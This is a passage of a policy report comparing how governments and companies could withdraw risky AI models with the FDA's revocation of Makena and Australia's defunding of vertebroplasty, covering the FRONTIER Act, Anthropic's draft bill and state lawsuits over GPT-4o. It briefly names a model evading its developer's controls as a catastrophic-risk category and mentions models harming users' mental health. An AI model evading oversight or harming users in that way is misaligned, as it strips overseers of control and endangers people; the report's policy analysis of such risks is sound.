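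| Weight the court gives the government's view | Considerable; it overturns only arbitrary or unlawful orders | None; it decides "without deference" |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Released models | Covered | Covered |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If Bot Mutiny's list is complete, the government couldn't block a model for helping to make a nerve agent. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical weapons as well.

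According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the sponsors' June draft would have had a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model. The idea of going to court first therefore didn't originate with Anthropic.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training or delaying internal use would come too late for a model already on sale. The mandatory assessments could help, but only if companies had to repeat them after release.

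### The dispute over who should decide

Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that without standards for evaluators, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now, because it would stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

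Both bills would displace state laws on frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws to be displaced. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could update the federal rules. But according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the federal rules. Anthropic has said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise it.

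The argument for a court is that officials could use a fast power against companies they dislike. Hashim, although critical of the draft, describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". A government order had already led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by making its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as export control.

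The bill's safeguards are also weakest at the start. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would review the provisional order. Apart from constitutional claims, the company couldn't go to court until the final order, which could take 45 days. That is a long time for customers whose software depends on the model. Still, requiring a full court case first seems worse when the danger is real, because the model would stay available during the case. A short suspension should also be possible on weaker evidence than a permanent withdrawal. Letting a judge review the provisional order within about a week would keep most of the speed and make abuse harder.

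Other critics worry that the leading companies will write rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Costly rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. This is less of a problem with the FRONTIER Act, since its most expensive duties apply only to the largest developers. But companies that help draft a law can also weaken the parts that would bind them, and the safety advocates accused Anthropic of something close to this.

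### The White House accord

While Congress debates, the White House is relying on voluntary commitments. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

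Outside auditors could discover that a company had missed its own deadline for re-testing a model. But because the accord is voluntary, an unfavorable audit wouldn't by itself give the government power to restrict anything.

### Consumer protection suits and deletion orders

State attorneys general can already sue under general laws against misleading or unfair business practices. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

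Such suits can address harms that SB 53 does not cover. Suicides and delusions among separate users of GPT-4o would not together count as a catastrophic risk under that law, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules that protect minors.

A court can order a company to change its conduct as well as pay. But these cases often take years, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before the states sued. A claim based on misleading statements also depends on what the company told its customers, so a developer that openly warned of a model's dangers would be harder to sue on that ground, even if the model was just as dangerous.

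The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has sometimes required companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with users' photos. In a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had unlawfully collected from children.

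These settlements went further than a withdrawal because the companies had to destroy the models, not just end access to them. The FTC required this because of how the companies had obtained or used the data. It couldn't use that reasoning to have a dangerous model deleted if the company had trained it on lawfully obtained data.

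## Makena: how a drug approval was revoked

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before it goes on sale, and it can later revoke that approval. In April 2023 it revoked the approval of Makena, a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth. Makena had been approved for twelve years, and it kept its approval for four years after a large trial found no benefit.

### Approval on early evidence

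To get ordinary approval, a company has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, usually in at least two good trials. Since 1992 the FDA has also had a faster route, accelerated approval, for serious diseases that lack good treatments. On this route, the FDA can accept an earlier sign that the drug works, such as shrinking tumours, if that sign is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then normally run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug has that benefit. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) describes fast withdrawal as the counterbalance to this early approval.

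The early sign used to judge Makena was the length of the pregnancy. Babies born before 37 weeks are more likely to die or fall seriously ill, but a longer pregnancy isn't a benefit in itself. If something in the womb is harming the baby, delaying the birth could make things worse. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that a fall in births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for evidence about the babies' health. The FDA approved Makena only on the third attempt, in February 2011, after new research had found that babies born a few weeks early did worse than those born at full term. The agency required a confirmatory trial, later known as PROLONG.

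### Two trials with different results

Both trials randomly assigned women to Makena or a placebo. All the women were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early.

| | Original trial | PROLONG |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1999–2002 | 2009–2018 |
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Place | 19 US university centres | Nine countries, with 23% of the women in the US |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% with Makena, 55% with placebo | 23% with Makena, 22% with placebo |
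| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% with Makena, 31% with placebo | 11% with Makena, 12% with placebo |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% with Makena, 17.2% with placebo | 5.4% with Makena, 5.2% with placebo |

The original trial was not designed to measure the babies' health. The company later compared the babies' health between the trial groups at the FDA's request and found no statistically significant difference.

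In the original trial, Makena reduced births before 37 weeks by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error from 7 to 28. PROLONG's best estimate was an increase of 1.3 points, with a margin of error from a 3.0-point reduction to a 5.4-point increase. Because the two ranges don't overlap, PROLONG came close to ruling out an effect as large as the original trial's, at least among the women it studied.

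The first trial's placebo group may explain part of the difference. The trial's designers had expected 37% of untreated women to give birth early, but 55% did. Among the women who received Makena, the rate was 37%, the same as the designers had expected without treatment. One centre, the University of Alabama, supplied 27% of the participants. The FDA found that race, earlier births and other risk factors didn't account for the conflicting results, and suggested that the first trial's result might have been a false positive.

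### From the failed trial to the final order

PROLONG's results came out in March 2019. That October, all 16 of the FDA's advisers agreed that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit to babies, and 13 thought the evidence no longer showed that Makena prevented early births. But they favoured withdrawal by only nine votes to seven, according to *Accelerated Removal* (Gaffney, 2024).

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and the maker, AMAG, requested a hearing nine days later. Covis Pharma then bought AMAG and continued the case. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it. Gaffney suggests the pandemic caused some of the delay, because senior officials had little time for anything else.

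A senior official from another FDA centre presided over the three-day hearing and described the arguments in a report to the commissioner (Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). Covis agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed the benefit, but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them in Russia and Ukraine, and that Makena might still help women at higher risk. The company had found signs of a benefit in a group of 87 participants, and proposed limiting the drug to similar women while it ran another trial.

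The drug centre replied that PROLONG showed no effect in any group its designers had chosen in advance, including American women and Black women. A benefit found in a group chosen afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a company that tests enough groups will find an apparent benefit by chance. Covis itself called its analysis "hypothesis generating".

Covis also said a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale. Most of the advisers disagreed, because women who could get the drug from a doctor would have little reason to risk a placebo. The committee's patient representative said she would have found a way to get the drug. The drug centre estimated that another trial would take at least ten years.

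Some supporters worried that withdrawing Makena would be unfair to Black women, who have higher rates of premature birth, because no other drug was approved to prevent it. Witten answered that the evidence did not show that Makena worked for any group, and that keeping an ineffective drug on the market could discourage companies from developing a better one. This seems right. The patients' need was real, but it was not evidence that Makena worked, and the drug had known risks, including blood clots.

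Several advisers pointed out that PROLONG had not proved Makena useless. One said they were "back to square zero" and didn't know whether it worked. The FDA could still withdraw approval, because its rules allow this when a drug "is not shown to be" effective. If the FDA had needed to prove that Makena never worked, it might never have succeeded, since a company can always suggest another group of patients who might benefit. But under the law the FDA "may" withdraw approval and doesn't have to, so the advisers also had to consider whether it should. They voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new trial.

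Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) reports that in March 2023 Covis offered to stop selling Makena but asked for a transition period so that patients could finish their 21-week courses. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist instead withdrew the approval on 6 April, effective immediately. The order also covered eight generic versions (Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023)). It made further distribution between states illegal, but the FDA did not announce a recall. The agency acknowledged that some stock was already in circulation and told patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider.

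Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market. Earlier manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made its intentions clear. Covis had good reason to resist, because a company can keep selling its drug throughout the proceedings. Doctors had already become more cautious by the hearing, where Covis said that use of Makena had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published.

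### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022, too late to affect Makena's case. Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023) explains that lawmakers were responding to criticism of the pathway and wanted companies to meet their obligations after approval. One complaint concerned "dangling" approvals, which King & Spalding's *Not Quite the Titanic* describes as approvals that stay in force although the company never finished the confirmatory trial or the trial failed. Withdrawals could also be slow, taking between one and 47 months for four cancer drugs in a study reported by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff.

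The reform made four main changes:

- The FDA can insist that the confirmatory trial is under way before it approves the drug. It must also set conditions for the trial, which can include a completion date.
- Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, and failing to pursue it diligently is now an offence.
- The company no longer has a right to a hearing. It gets a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy and a written appeal, and the public can comment. It can request an advisory committee only if one hasn't already considered the matter (Covington's *Return of the UFA Riders* (2022)).
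- The law now lets the FDA act when evidence demonstrates that a drug is "not shown to be safe or effective" (U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*). The old law said "not safe or effective", although the FDA's own rules already used the newer wording.

The FDA first used the new procedure for Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug. Gaffney counts 232 days from the proposal to the final order, compared with 914 for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easier case, because its confirmatory trial suggested that the drug shortened patients' lives, and the company had stopped selling it.

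The count also leaves out the time before the FDA made its proposal. Going by the dates in the same analysis, that stage took about 19 months for Makena and 26 for Pepaxto. Pepaxto's took that long partly because its maker asked to withdraw the drug and then changed its mind. In all, Pepaxto kept its approval for nearly three years after the trial data appeared. The new procedure sets no deadline for making a proposal or finishing the case.

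Starting trials earlier may help more than shortening appeals. PROLONG began in 2009 and didn't finish until 2018. American women became much harder to recruit once they could get Makena without joining a trial. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies the FDA requires after approval are behind schedule or overdue.

The FDA can also withdraw approval for one use of a drug and keep it for another. In September 2026 it ended the accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown that the drug helped patients live longer. Doctors can still use it with another medicine as maintenance treatment (Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

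### Four ways to reopen an approval

Accelerated approval is one of several legal ways to review a product after it goes on sale. They differ most in who must prove what and in what happens if no one acts.

| Design | Example | Who carries the burden of proof | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on condition of later evidence | Makena | The company must run the trial; the FDA must open the case, but need only find the benefit unproven | The drug stays approved |
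| Approval that expires unless renewed | EU conditional authorisation of medicines | The company must show each year that benefits still outweigh risks | The authorisation lapses |
| Review at fixed intervals | US pesticides, every 15 years | The company must justify its product, but the regulator must finish the review and start any cancellation | The pesticide stays on sale |
| Emergency suspension | The weedkiller DCPA | The regulator must show an imminent hazard | The product stays on sale |

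The European Union gives some medicines a conditional authorisation that lasts one year. It ends automatically if the company doesn't apply to renew it, but a company that applies on time can keep selling the medicine until the European Commission decides. In September 2023 the EU's expert committee recommended against renewing Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. The Commission sent the question back to the committee, and the authorisation didn't end until March 2025. An expiry date therefore forces the company to act, but the regulator can still be slow.

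Periodic review requires the regulator to look at a product even when nobody has complained, but missing the deadline may have no consequences. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was supposed to finish its first reviews of older pesticides by October 2022. Congress moved that deadline to October 2026 in the same spending act that reformed accelerated approval, and the pesticides remained legal in the meantime.

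The EPA was slow to review the pesticide DCPA but quick to suspend it. In 2013 the agency ordered DCPA's maker to supply more than 20 studies, including one on the thyroid, by January 2016. The thyroid study arrived in August 2022. Based on that study, the EPA concluded that DCPA could harm unborn babies whose mothers were exposed to it. In August 2024 it suspended all sales and use with immediate effect, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. Such an order lapses after 90 days unless the EPA starts proceedings to cancel the product permanently.

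The power to suspend a product immediately is of little use until the regulator has the evidence. The EPA had to wait more than nine years for the company to produce the evidence on DCPA.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Most AI models go on sale without regulatory approval, which changes the burden of proof. The FDA could remove Makena because it no longer met the standard for approval. A government that never set a standard for releasing a model usually has to show that the model is dangerous to withdraw it. The European Commission's powers over models and those in the FRONTIER Act both start from evidence of a risk or a breach of the rules.

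Makena also had no demonstrated benefit, so the FDA's drug centre could argue that any risk was too much. A model that writes software for millions of people plainly has benefits, and a regulator has to weigh them against a risk that may be very hard to estimate. Ending access to such a model immediately would do more damage than it did with Makena.

The timescales don't match either. Makena's formal withdrawal took 30 months, longer than GPT-4o lasted in ChatGPT. A procedure that slow would often end after the company had retired the model, though it could still matter for open-weight models, which people can keep using indefinitely.

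The biggest difference is that no AI test has the authority of PROLONG. Both sides had accepted in advance that the trial would measure whether Makena helped babies, and Covis could not deny that the trial had failed. An AI company could run a similar trial for a common harm, for instance by randomly assigning people different versions of a chatbot and measuring their emotional reliance on it. But a trial of users couldn't detect a rare catastrophic risk, such as a model raising the yearly chance of a biological attack by one in 10,000.

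Developers therefore rely on substitute measures, much as the FDA did when it approved Makena. A model that fails to plan a nerve-agent attack in a test is reasonably likely to be safe in that respect, but the test doesn't measure real attacks. AI companies in effect give their own models accelerated approval, usually without committing to a confirmatory study.

Before releasing a model, a company could commit to specific follow-up tests, a deadline for finishing them and the results that would make it restrict the model. It should also start collecting data before release. PROLONG lost its American volunteers once Makena was on sale, and OpenAI had no early figures on emotional reliance to compare with those from 2025.

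The "not shown" standard would also work well for AI models. If new agent software undermines a company's evidence that a model can't help with an attack, nobody may be able to prove quickly that the model can. The company could have a fixed time, perhaps a month, to produce new evidence. If it missed the deadline, it would have to limit the model to vetted customers or switch off the risky tools. An automatic restriction would do less harm than an automatic withdrawal, and would give the company a reason to finish its tests promptly. The restriction should stay in place during any appeal, because otherwise the company would have the same incentive as Covis to prolong the case.

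The Makena case also shows one way to choose who decides. One part of the FDA argued for withdrawal, an official from another part ran the hearing, and the acting commissioner stepped aside because of earlier involvement in the case. Most AI companies could easily copy this separation by giving the final decision on a disputed model to someone who had not approved its release.

The FDA's order withdrawing approval of Makena also withdrew approval of its generics. The agency had warned the generics' makers at the start that they would lose their approvals if Makena did. A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons should likewise withdraw the versions that customers have fine-tuned, and should warn those customers and any outside hosts of this possibility as soon as it opens the review.

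## Vertebroplasty in Australia, and why health systems rarely stop funding treatments

The FDA could take Makena off the market, but a public health insurer has a milder option: it can stop paying for a treatment. Doctors can still offer the treatment to patients who pay for it themselves. Health researchers use the term disinvestment for withdrawing some or all funding from a treatment that gives little benefit for its cost. Insurers rarely do this, but Australia stopped funding vertebroplasty, a procedure in which a doctor injects acrylic cement into a broken bone in the spine, in 2011. Ten years later, Australia began funding the procedure again, but for a narrower group of patients.

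### Interim funding and two negative trials

Doctors began using vertebroplasty for spinal tumours in the 1980s, and within a decade many were using it for fractures caused by osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. *Vertebroplasty for acute painful osteoporotic fracture* (Bird, Diamond and Clark, 2017) acknowledges that the early trials were small, mostly not randomised, and had no placebo group. Such trials can easily make a fracture treatment look more effective than it is, because the pain tends to fade with time anyway.

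The Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) advises Australia's health minister on what the country's public insurer, Medicare, should fund. It assessed vertebroplasty in 2004–05. *Review of interim funded service*, by Doidge, Merlin and colleagues, reports that the minister then agreed to fund the procedure on an interim basis, with a review planned within five years.

Two trials published in August 2009 compared vertebroplasty with a sham, in which doctors imitated the procedure without injecting cement. *A Randomized Trial of Vertebroplasty for Painful Osteoporotic Vertebral Fractures* (Buchbinder, Osborne and colleagues, 2009) enrolled 78 people. After three months, pain had fallen by an average of 2.6 points on a ten-point scale with vertebroplasty and 1.9 points with the sham, a difference that chance could explain. *A randomized trial of vertebroplasty for osteoporotic spinal fractures*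 (Kallmes, Comstock and colleagues, 2009) enrolled 131 people and found no significant difference in pain or disability after one month. Both groups in this second trial felt better straight after the procedure, which helps explain why doctors were so confident in it.

MSAC was already due to review vertebroplasty, so nobody had to open a case against the treatment. The review finished in April 2011, a little after the 2010 target reported in Interventional News' *Vertebroplasty to receive Medicare funding in Australia*. Doidge and colleagues concluded that vertebroplasty was no more effective than a placebo, but thought it might help some patients with recent, unstable fractures and pain that nothing else controlled. MSAC advised against further funding, and Medicare stopped paying for the procedure that year.

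### A narrower return

Bird, Diamond and Clark had been treating patients in Sydney who seemed to benefit, often dramatically. They argued that the 2009 trials had enrolled the wrong patients, whose fractures were months old, and had used too little cement. In *Safety and efficacy of vertebroplasty for acute painful osteoporotic fractures (VAPOUR)*, Clark, Bird and colleagues (2016) reported a trial of the procedure in people with severe pain and fractures less than six weeks old. The table draws on all three trials and on a comparison by Bird and colleagues.

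| | Kallmes and colleagues | Buchbinder and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 131 | 78 | 120 |
| Average age of fracture | 23 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Already in hospital | None | Not reported | 57% |
| Average amount of cement | 2.6 ml | 2.8 ml | 7.5 ml |
| Main pain measure | Average pain after 1 month | Average pain after 3 months | Share with pain below 4 out of 10 after 14 days |
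| Advantage of vertebroplasty | 0.7 points (margin of error −0.3 to 1.7) | 0.6 points (−0.7 to 1.8) | 44% against 21% |

The trials' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. MSAC's *Public Summary Document Application No. 1466* (2019) gives VAPOUR's average improvement in pain as 12%, presumably about 1.2 points out of ten. That is within the margins of error of both 2009 trials, although they measured pain later. So those trials did not rule out a benefit of the size VAPOUR found. PROLONG, by contrast, came close to ruling out the effect found in Makena's first trial. MSAC thought chance alone could explain the variation between the vertebroplasty trials. A 2018 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, put the average improvement at 7%.

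There were other reasons for caution about VAPOUR. One hospital treated 85% of the trial's patients. CareFusion paid for the trial with a grant, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Controlled Trial of Vertebroplasty for Acute Painful Osteoporotic Fractures* records that the doctors used CareFusion's kits. But Bird and colleagues say the company had no role in the design or analysis. Another trial, VERTOS IV, found no benefit in 180 people with fractures up to nine weeks old, according to the limbic, a medical news site.

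The Interventional Radiology Society of Australasia applied to have the funding restored. Its members perform vertebroplasty and included VAPOUR's chief investigator. MSAC refused in November 2018 because it was unsure that the benefit was large enough to matter and feared that doctors would use the procedure on other patients. In March 2019 it put off a decision, called a meeting of clinicians and patient groups, and asked for an independent analysis of individual patients' data from all the trials, but nobody could supply one.

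In April 2020 MSAC supported funding anyway. MSAC's *Public Summary Document Application No. 1466* (2020) describes "moderate confidence" in a worthwhile benefit for a small group. The committee also thought it unfair that only people who could pay were getting the procedure. It limited funding to patients with severe pain that opiates controlled poorly, caused by a fracture no more than three weeks old in the part of the spine where the chest meets the lower back. The evidence for the three-week limit was weak because it came mainly from a subgroup of VAPOUR's patients. MSAC considered funding the procedure only for patients already in hospital, which would have made it better value, but worried that doctors would admit people just so they qualified.

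The larger amount of cement may also carry more risk. In a Taiwanese study that MSAC examined, cement leaked in two-thirds of procedures. The leaks rarely did serious harm, but the rate at which cement reached the lungs rose from zero with less than 3.5 ml to 0.9% with more than 7 ml. The applicants blamed poor technique.

Medicare began paying for vertebroplasty on 1 November 2021, according to MBS Online's *New MBS item 35401 for vertebroplasty* (2021). The radiologists' society collects data on each patient and on complications, and sends the data to the health department every six months. MSAC was to review the item after about two years. At first only interventional radiologists could claim the payment, but a later version of the rules, on the page *Back, neck and spine*, also lets trained neurosurgeons, neurologists and orthopaedic surgeons claim it.

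It is hard to say whether Australia was wrong to stop funding vertebroplasty in 2011. If VAPOUR is right, about one in four suitable patients went without substantial early pain relief for a decade unless they paid for the procedure themselves. But the decision fitted the evidence at the time, and it helped produce better evidence, because Bird and colleagues found it easier to recruit patients once the procedure was no longer part of routine care. Makena's makers found recruitment harder because their drug stayed on sale.

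### How rarely health systems disinvest

Vertebroplasty is unusual in having a documented removal from public funding. In July 2015, Calabrò, La Torre and colleagues searched the websites of 62 agencies that assess treatments for European health systems and found only ten relevant projects (*Disinvestment in healthcare*, 2018). Eight were about methods and one was a workshop session. The only case study was a database in which NICE, the English agency, listed more than 90 practices that doctors should stop or not use routinely.

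The survey probably undercounts. It searched only for the word "disinvestment" and included only documents in English or Italian, so it would have missed an agency that did the same work under another name. It also counted publications, and a health system can stop paying for something without publishing a study of it.

Monash Health, a large network of hospitals and clinics in Melbourne, had successfully set up a system for assessing new treatments before introducing them. Its SHARE programme tried to create a similar system for removing old ones. Harris, Green and Elshaug (2017), in *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 10*, report that the programme had "limited success" when it tried to put its plans into practice. They add that more than a decade of research had produced little published evidence of successful disinvestment anywhere. Monash Health's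 staff could clearly assess treatments, so a general lack of competence can't explain why the second programme did worse than the first.

Health systems also have many candidates for removal. In 2012 Elshaug and other researchers listed 156 services in Australia that were possibly of low value, but listing a service does not end its funding. Cadeddu, Regazzi and colleagues (2023), in *The added value of applying a disinvestment approach*, describe a detailed Basque guideline that takes a health system through removal in seven phases, but note that data on its use are scarce. They also found no large example in Italy of disinvestment based on formal assessment.

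### Why stopping is harder than starting

Usually nobody is responsible for proposing that a health system stop funding a treatment. A manufacturer or a society of specialists applies to have a new treatment funded, and an agency has to respond. Few people gain enough from removing an old treatment to apply for its removal. *Processes, contexts, and rationale for disinvestment* (Wilson, Ellen and colleagues, 2014) points out that agencies have therefore put much more effort into assessing new treatments than existing ones. Insurers may also wait for one another. The Incidental Economist's *How comparative effectiveness fails* reports that American insurers still covered vertebroplasty more than two years after the 2009 trials, and that some private insurers had looked to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to act first.

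Evidence about existing treatments is scarce partly because funding makes it harder to collect. The people who provide a funded treatment have little to gain from another trial and could lose their payments. Patients may also be unwilling to go without the treatment for long. Kallmes and colleagues let patients switch groups after a month, and by three months 43% of those who had received the sham procedure had switched, which made longer comparisons difficult. Insurers' payment records show who received a treatment but not whether it worked. In Australia those records ended when the funding did, so MSAC had no figures on how often doctors performed vertebroplasty after 2011.

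Insurers also tend to ask for more proof to remove a treatment than to add it. US Medicare had covered vertebroplasty since 2001, and almost all private insurers since 2007, before anyone had published a trial comparing it with a sham procedure. Two such trials with negative findings were not enough to end the coverage. Researchers who studied the episode think negative findings very rarely undo a coverage decision, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The power behind payers' coverage decisions*. One reason may be that supporters can point to patients whom a negative trial left out, as Covis did for Makena.

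Australia and the United States had evidence from the same two trials but made opposite decisions about funding vertebroplasty. The countries differ in many ways, including the number of insurers, but the terms of the original funding probably mattered. Australia's listing was interim, so supporters had to justify continuing it, whereas American coverage would continue unless someone ended it.

When a health system stops funding a treatment, the losses also fall on a few organised people, while the savings are spread across everyone. The Australian fee for vertebroplasty was $710.50 in 2021, of which Medicare paid $532.90. If doctors performed 1,000 procedures a year, ending the payments would save about two cents a year per Australian. A specialist who performed 50 of them would have more than $35,000 a year in fees at stake, and so would be much more likely than a taxpayer to write to the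 committee.

Specialists still lobby over funding decisions. The American College of Radiology (2025) and two other societies asked a Washington State committee to reopen its decision on covering vertebroplasty. In The Hospitalist, the cardiologist Rita Redberg says the agency that runs US Medicare "needs a lot more political cover" to make cuts, and recalls its 2007 proposal to restrict payment for heart scans. It would be unfair to attribute such lobbying only to self-interest, because Australia's radiologists and their colleagues ran a blinded trial that could have proved them wrong. Nobody on the other side had a reason to pay for that trial.

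Finally, the word "disinvestment" makes people suspicious. For *Unloading the excess baggage*, Kamaruzaman, Grieve and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in Malaysian health care. Most supported disinvestment, but some saw it as an excuse for cutting budgets, and one said colleagues could take a reassessment as criticism of earlier decisions. People who approved a treatment then have a reason to defend it that has nothing to do with patients. Harris and colleagues avoided the word's bad associations by building their framework around "resource allocation", which covers spending more as well as less.

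### What has worked

The date attached to vertebroplasty's funding is the most convincing success in this material. Because of it, MSAC had to review the funding by a rough deadline, and nobody had to be accused of a mistake. MSAC was also lucky that two good trials appeared in time for the review. Without them, it would have had to choose between extending the funding on weak evidence and ending it for lack of proof. Paul Ginsburg, a health economist quoted in The Hospitalist, wants US Medicare to make all new coverage provisional and to end it if no evidence arrives. That would decide in advance what happens when there are no good trials, but patients would lose coverage if nobody ran one.

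Good evidence can change what doctors do even when insurers keep paying. According to NEJM Clinician, the number of vertebroplasties under US Medicare rose steadily from about 14,000 in 2001 to 30,000 in 2009. In *Were VCF patients at higher risk of mortality following the 2009 publication*, Ong, Beall and colleagues (2017) found that the use of vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty, a similar procedure that uses a balloon to make room for the cement, fell steeply over the next five years. Referrals had dropped after the 2009 trials. In Australia, use was also falling before the country's own Medicare stopped paying. A count of official removals therefore understates how often doctors abandon a treatment.

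Ong and colleagues regard the fall in American use as harmful, because patients with these fractures died at a higher rate in the same years. That isn't strong evidence of harm, because doctors may avoid operating on the frailest patients, who are more likely to die anyway, and other things changed over those five years.

Wilson and colleagues mention 44 disinvestment initiatives in British Columbia and $40 million saved in Alberta. But Alberta's savings came from "efficiency gains", which do not necessarily mean that anyone stopped providing a poor treatment.

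It may be easier to replace a treatment than to remove it. A manager in the Malaysian study said that women preferred a new cervical cancer test to a yearly smear. They could do the new test themselves and needed it only every five years. An Italian project described by Calabrò and colleagues produced guidelines for introducing a test of this type and dropping the old one at the same time. Patients lose nothing they value in such a swap, and the laboratory still has work. Vertebroplasty had no such replacement. The radiologists told MSAC that the only alternative for their patients was opiates, which can cause confusion and delirium in old people.

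### Testing the barriers against AI

An AI company seems much better placed to withdraw a model than a health system is to stop funding a treatment. It can switch off a hosted model centrally, without persuading thousands of doctors, and it usually has a newer model to offer instead. Some of the barriers remain, though. The table separates what is documented in the AI cases from what is inferred.

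| Barrier in health care | Documented in AI | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the task | Anthropic has an officer in charge of its policy, but its second Risk Report spent about one page of more than 60 on misalignment in all models except the strongest two | Older models get little attention because no one has the specific job of re-testing them |
| Data are thin | OpenAI had the conversations but had not searched them for psychological distress; none of nine companies lets outsiders match a served model to its safety tests | Companies would look sooner if outsiders could see the data |
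| Removal needs more proof | OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Sol on sale after the July incidents and shelved the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra over partly similar faults | The different starting points explain the different decisions |
| Losses fall on organised groups | OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested | Business customers would resist a withdrawal just as hard |
| The word breeds distrust | OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal as a retirement, although the Wall Street Journal reported concerns about harm | Companies avoid the word "withdrawal" because it suggests fault |

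The biggest difference is who gains from stopping. Australia's Medicare saves money each time it doesn't pay for a vertebroplasty, so it has at least a weak reason to look for treatments to drop. An AI company earns money from each request a model answers, but it also pays for the computing, which is why companies retire old models so readily. Health systems drop too few treatments. AI companies often retire models, but mostly because of cost and popularity, so a popular model that is cheap to run could stay in use longer than a safe but expensive one, even if the popular model has a serious fault.

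The company also holds most of the evidence. MSAC didn't sell vertebroplasty, and it could read two published trials by researchers who didn't need its permission. Outsiders don't have that freedom with a hosted model, and they can't see how other people use it. An AI company that announced interim approval for a model and then reviewed the model itself would be like the radiologists' society deciding on its own application. The outside evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to MSAC's role, although the company would choose and pay them.

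A ready successor makes stopping much easier, as the cervical test did, but only if the successor is better in the respect that matters. OpenAI had no assurance of this when it first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Before replacing a model because of a fault, a company should run the replacement through the test that exposed the fault.

Euphemisms may also do more harm in AI than in health care. Calling disinvestment "resource allocation" does patients little harm, because the trial results are public anyway. But when a company withdraws a model for safety reasons and calls it a retirement, the public may have no other way to learn about the safety problem.

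Vertebroplasty came back because doctors could still perform and study it after the funding ended. When a company withdraws a hosted model, outside researchers lose access along with customers, so nobody could run the equivalent of VAPOUR to find out whether the model was safe for some narrower use, or whether the original finding was wrong. Companies could avoid this by keeping a withdrawn model's weights under tight security and letting vetted researchers test it. If the company later restored the model for a few uses, somebody outside the company should collect the data on how it behaved. Australia didn't manage to arrange this for vertebroplasty.

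## How health agencies choose what to reassess, applied to AI models

Australia reviewed vertebroplasty because the procedure's interim funding came with a review date. Most treatments have no such date, and a health system pays for thousands of them, so an agency has to choose which ones to reassess. Several countries have set out how they find and rank candidates. AI developers and regulators face a similar choice because there are more models on the market than they have time to re-test.

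### Finding candidates

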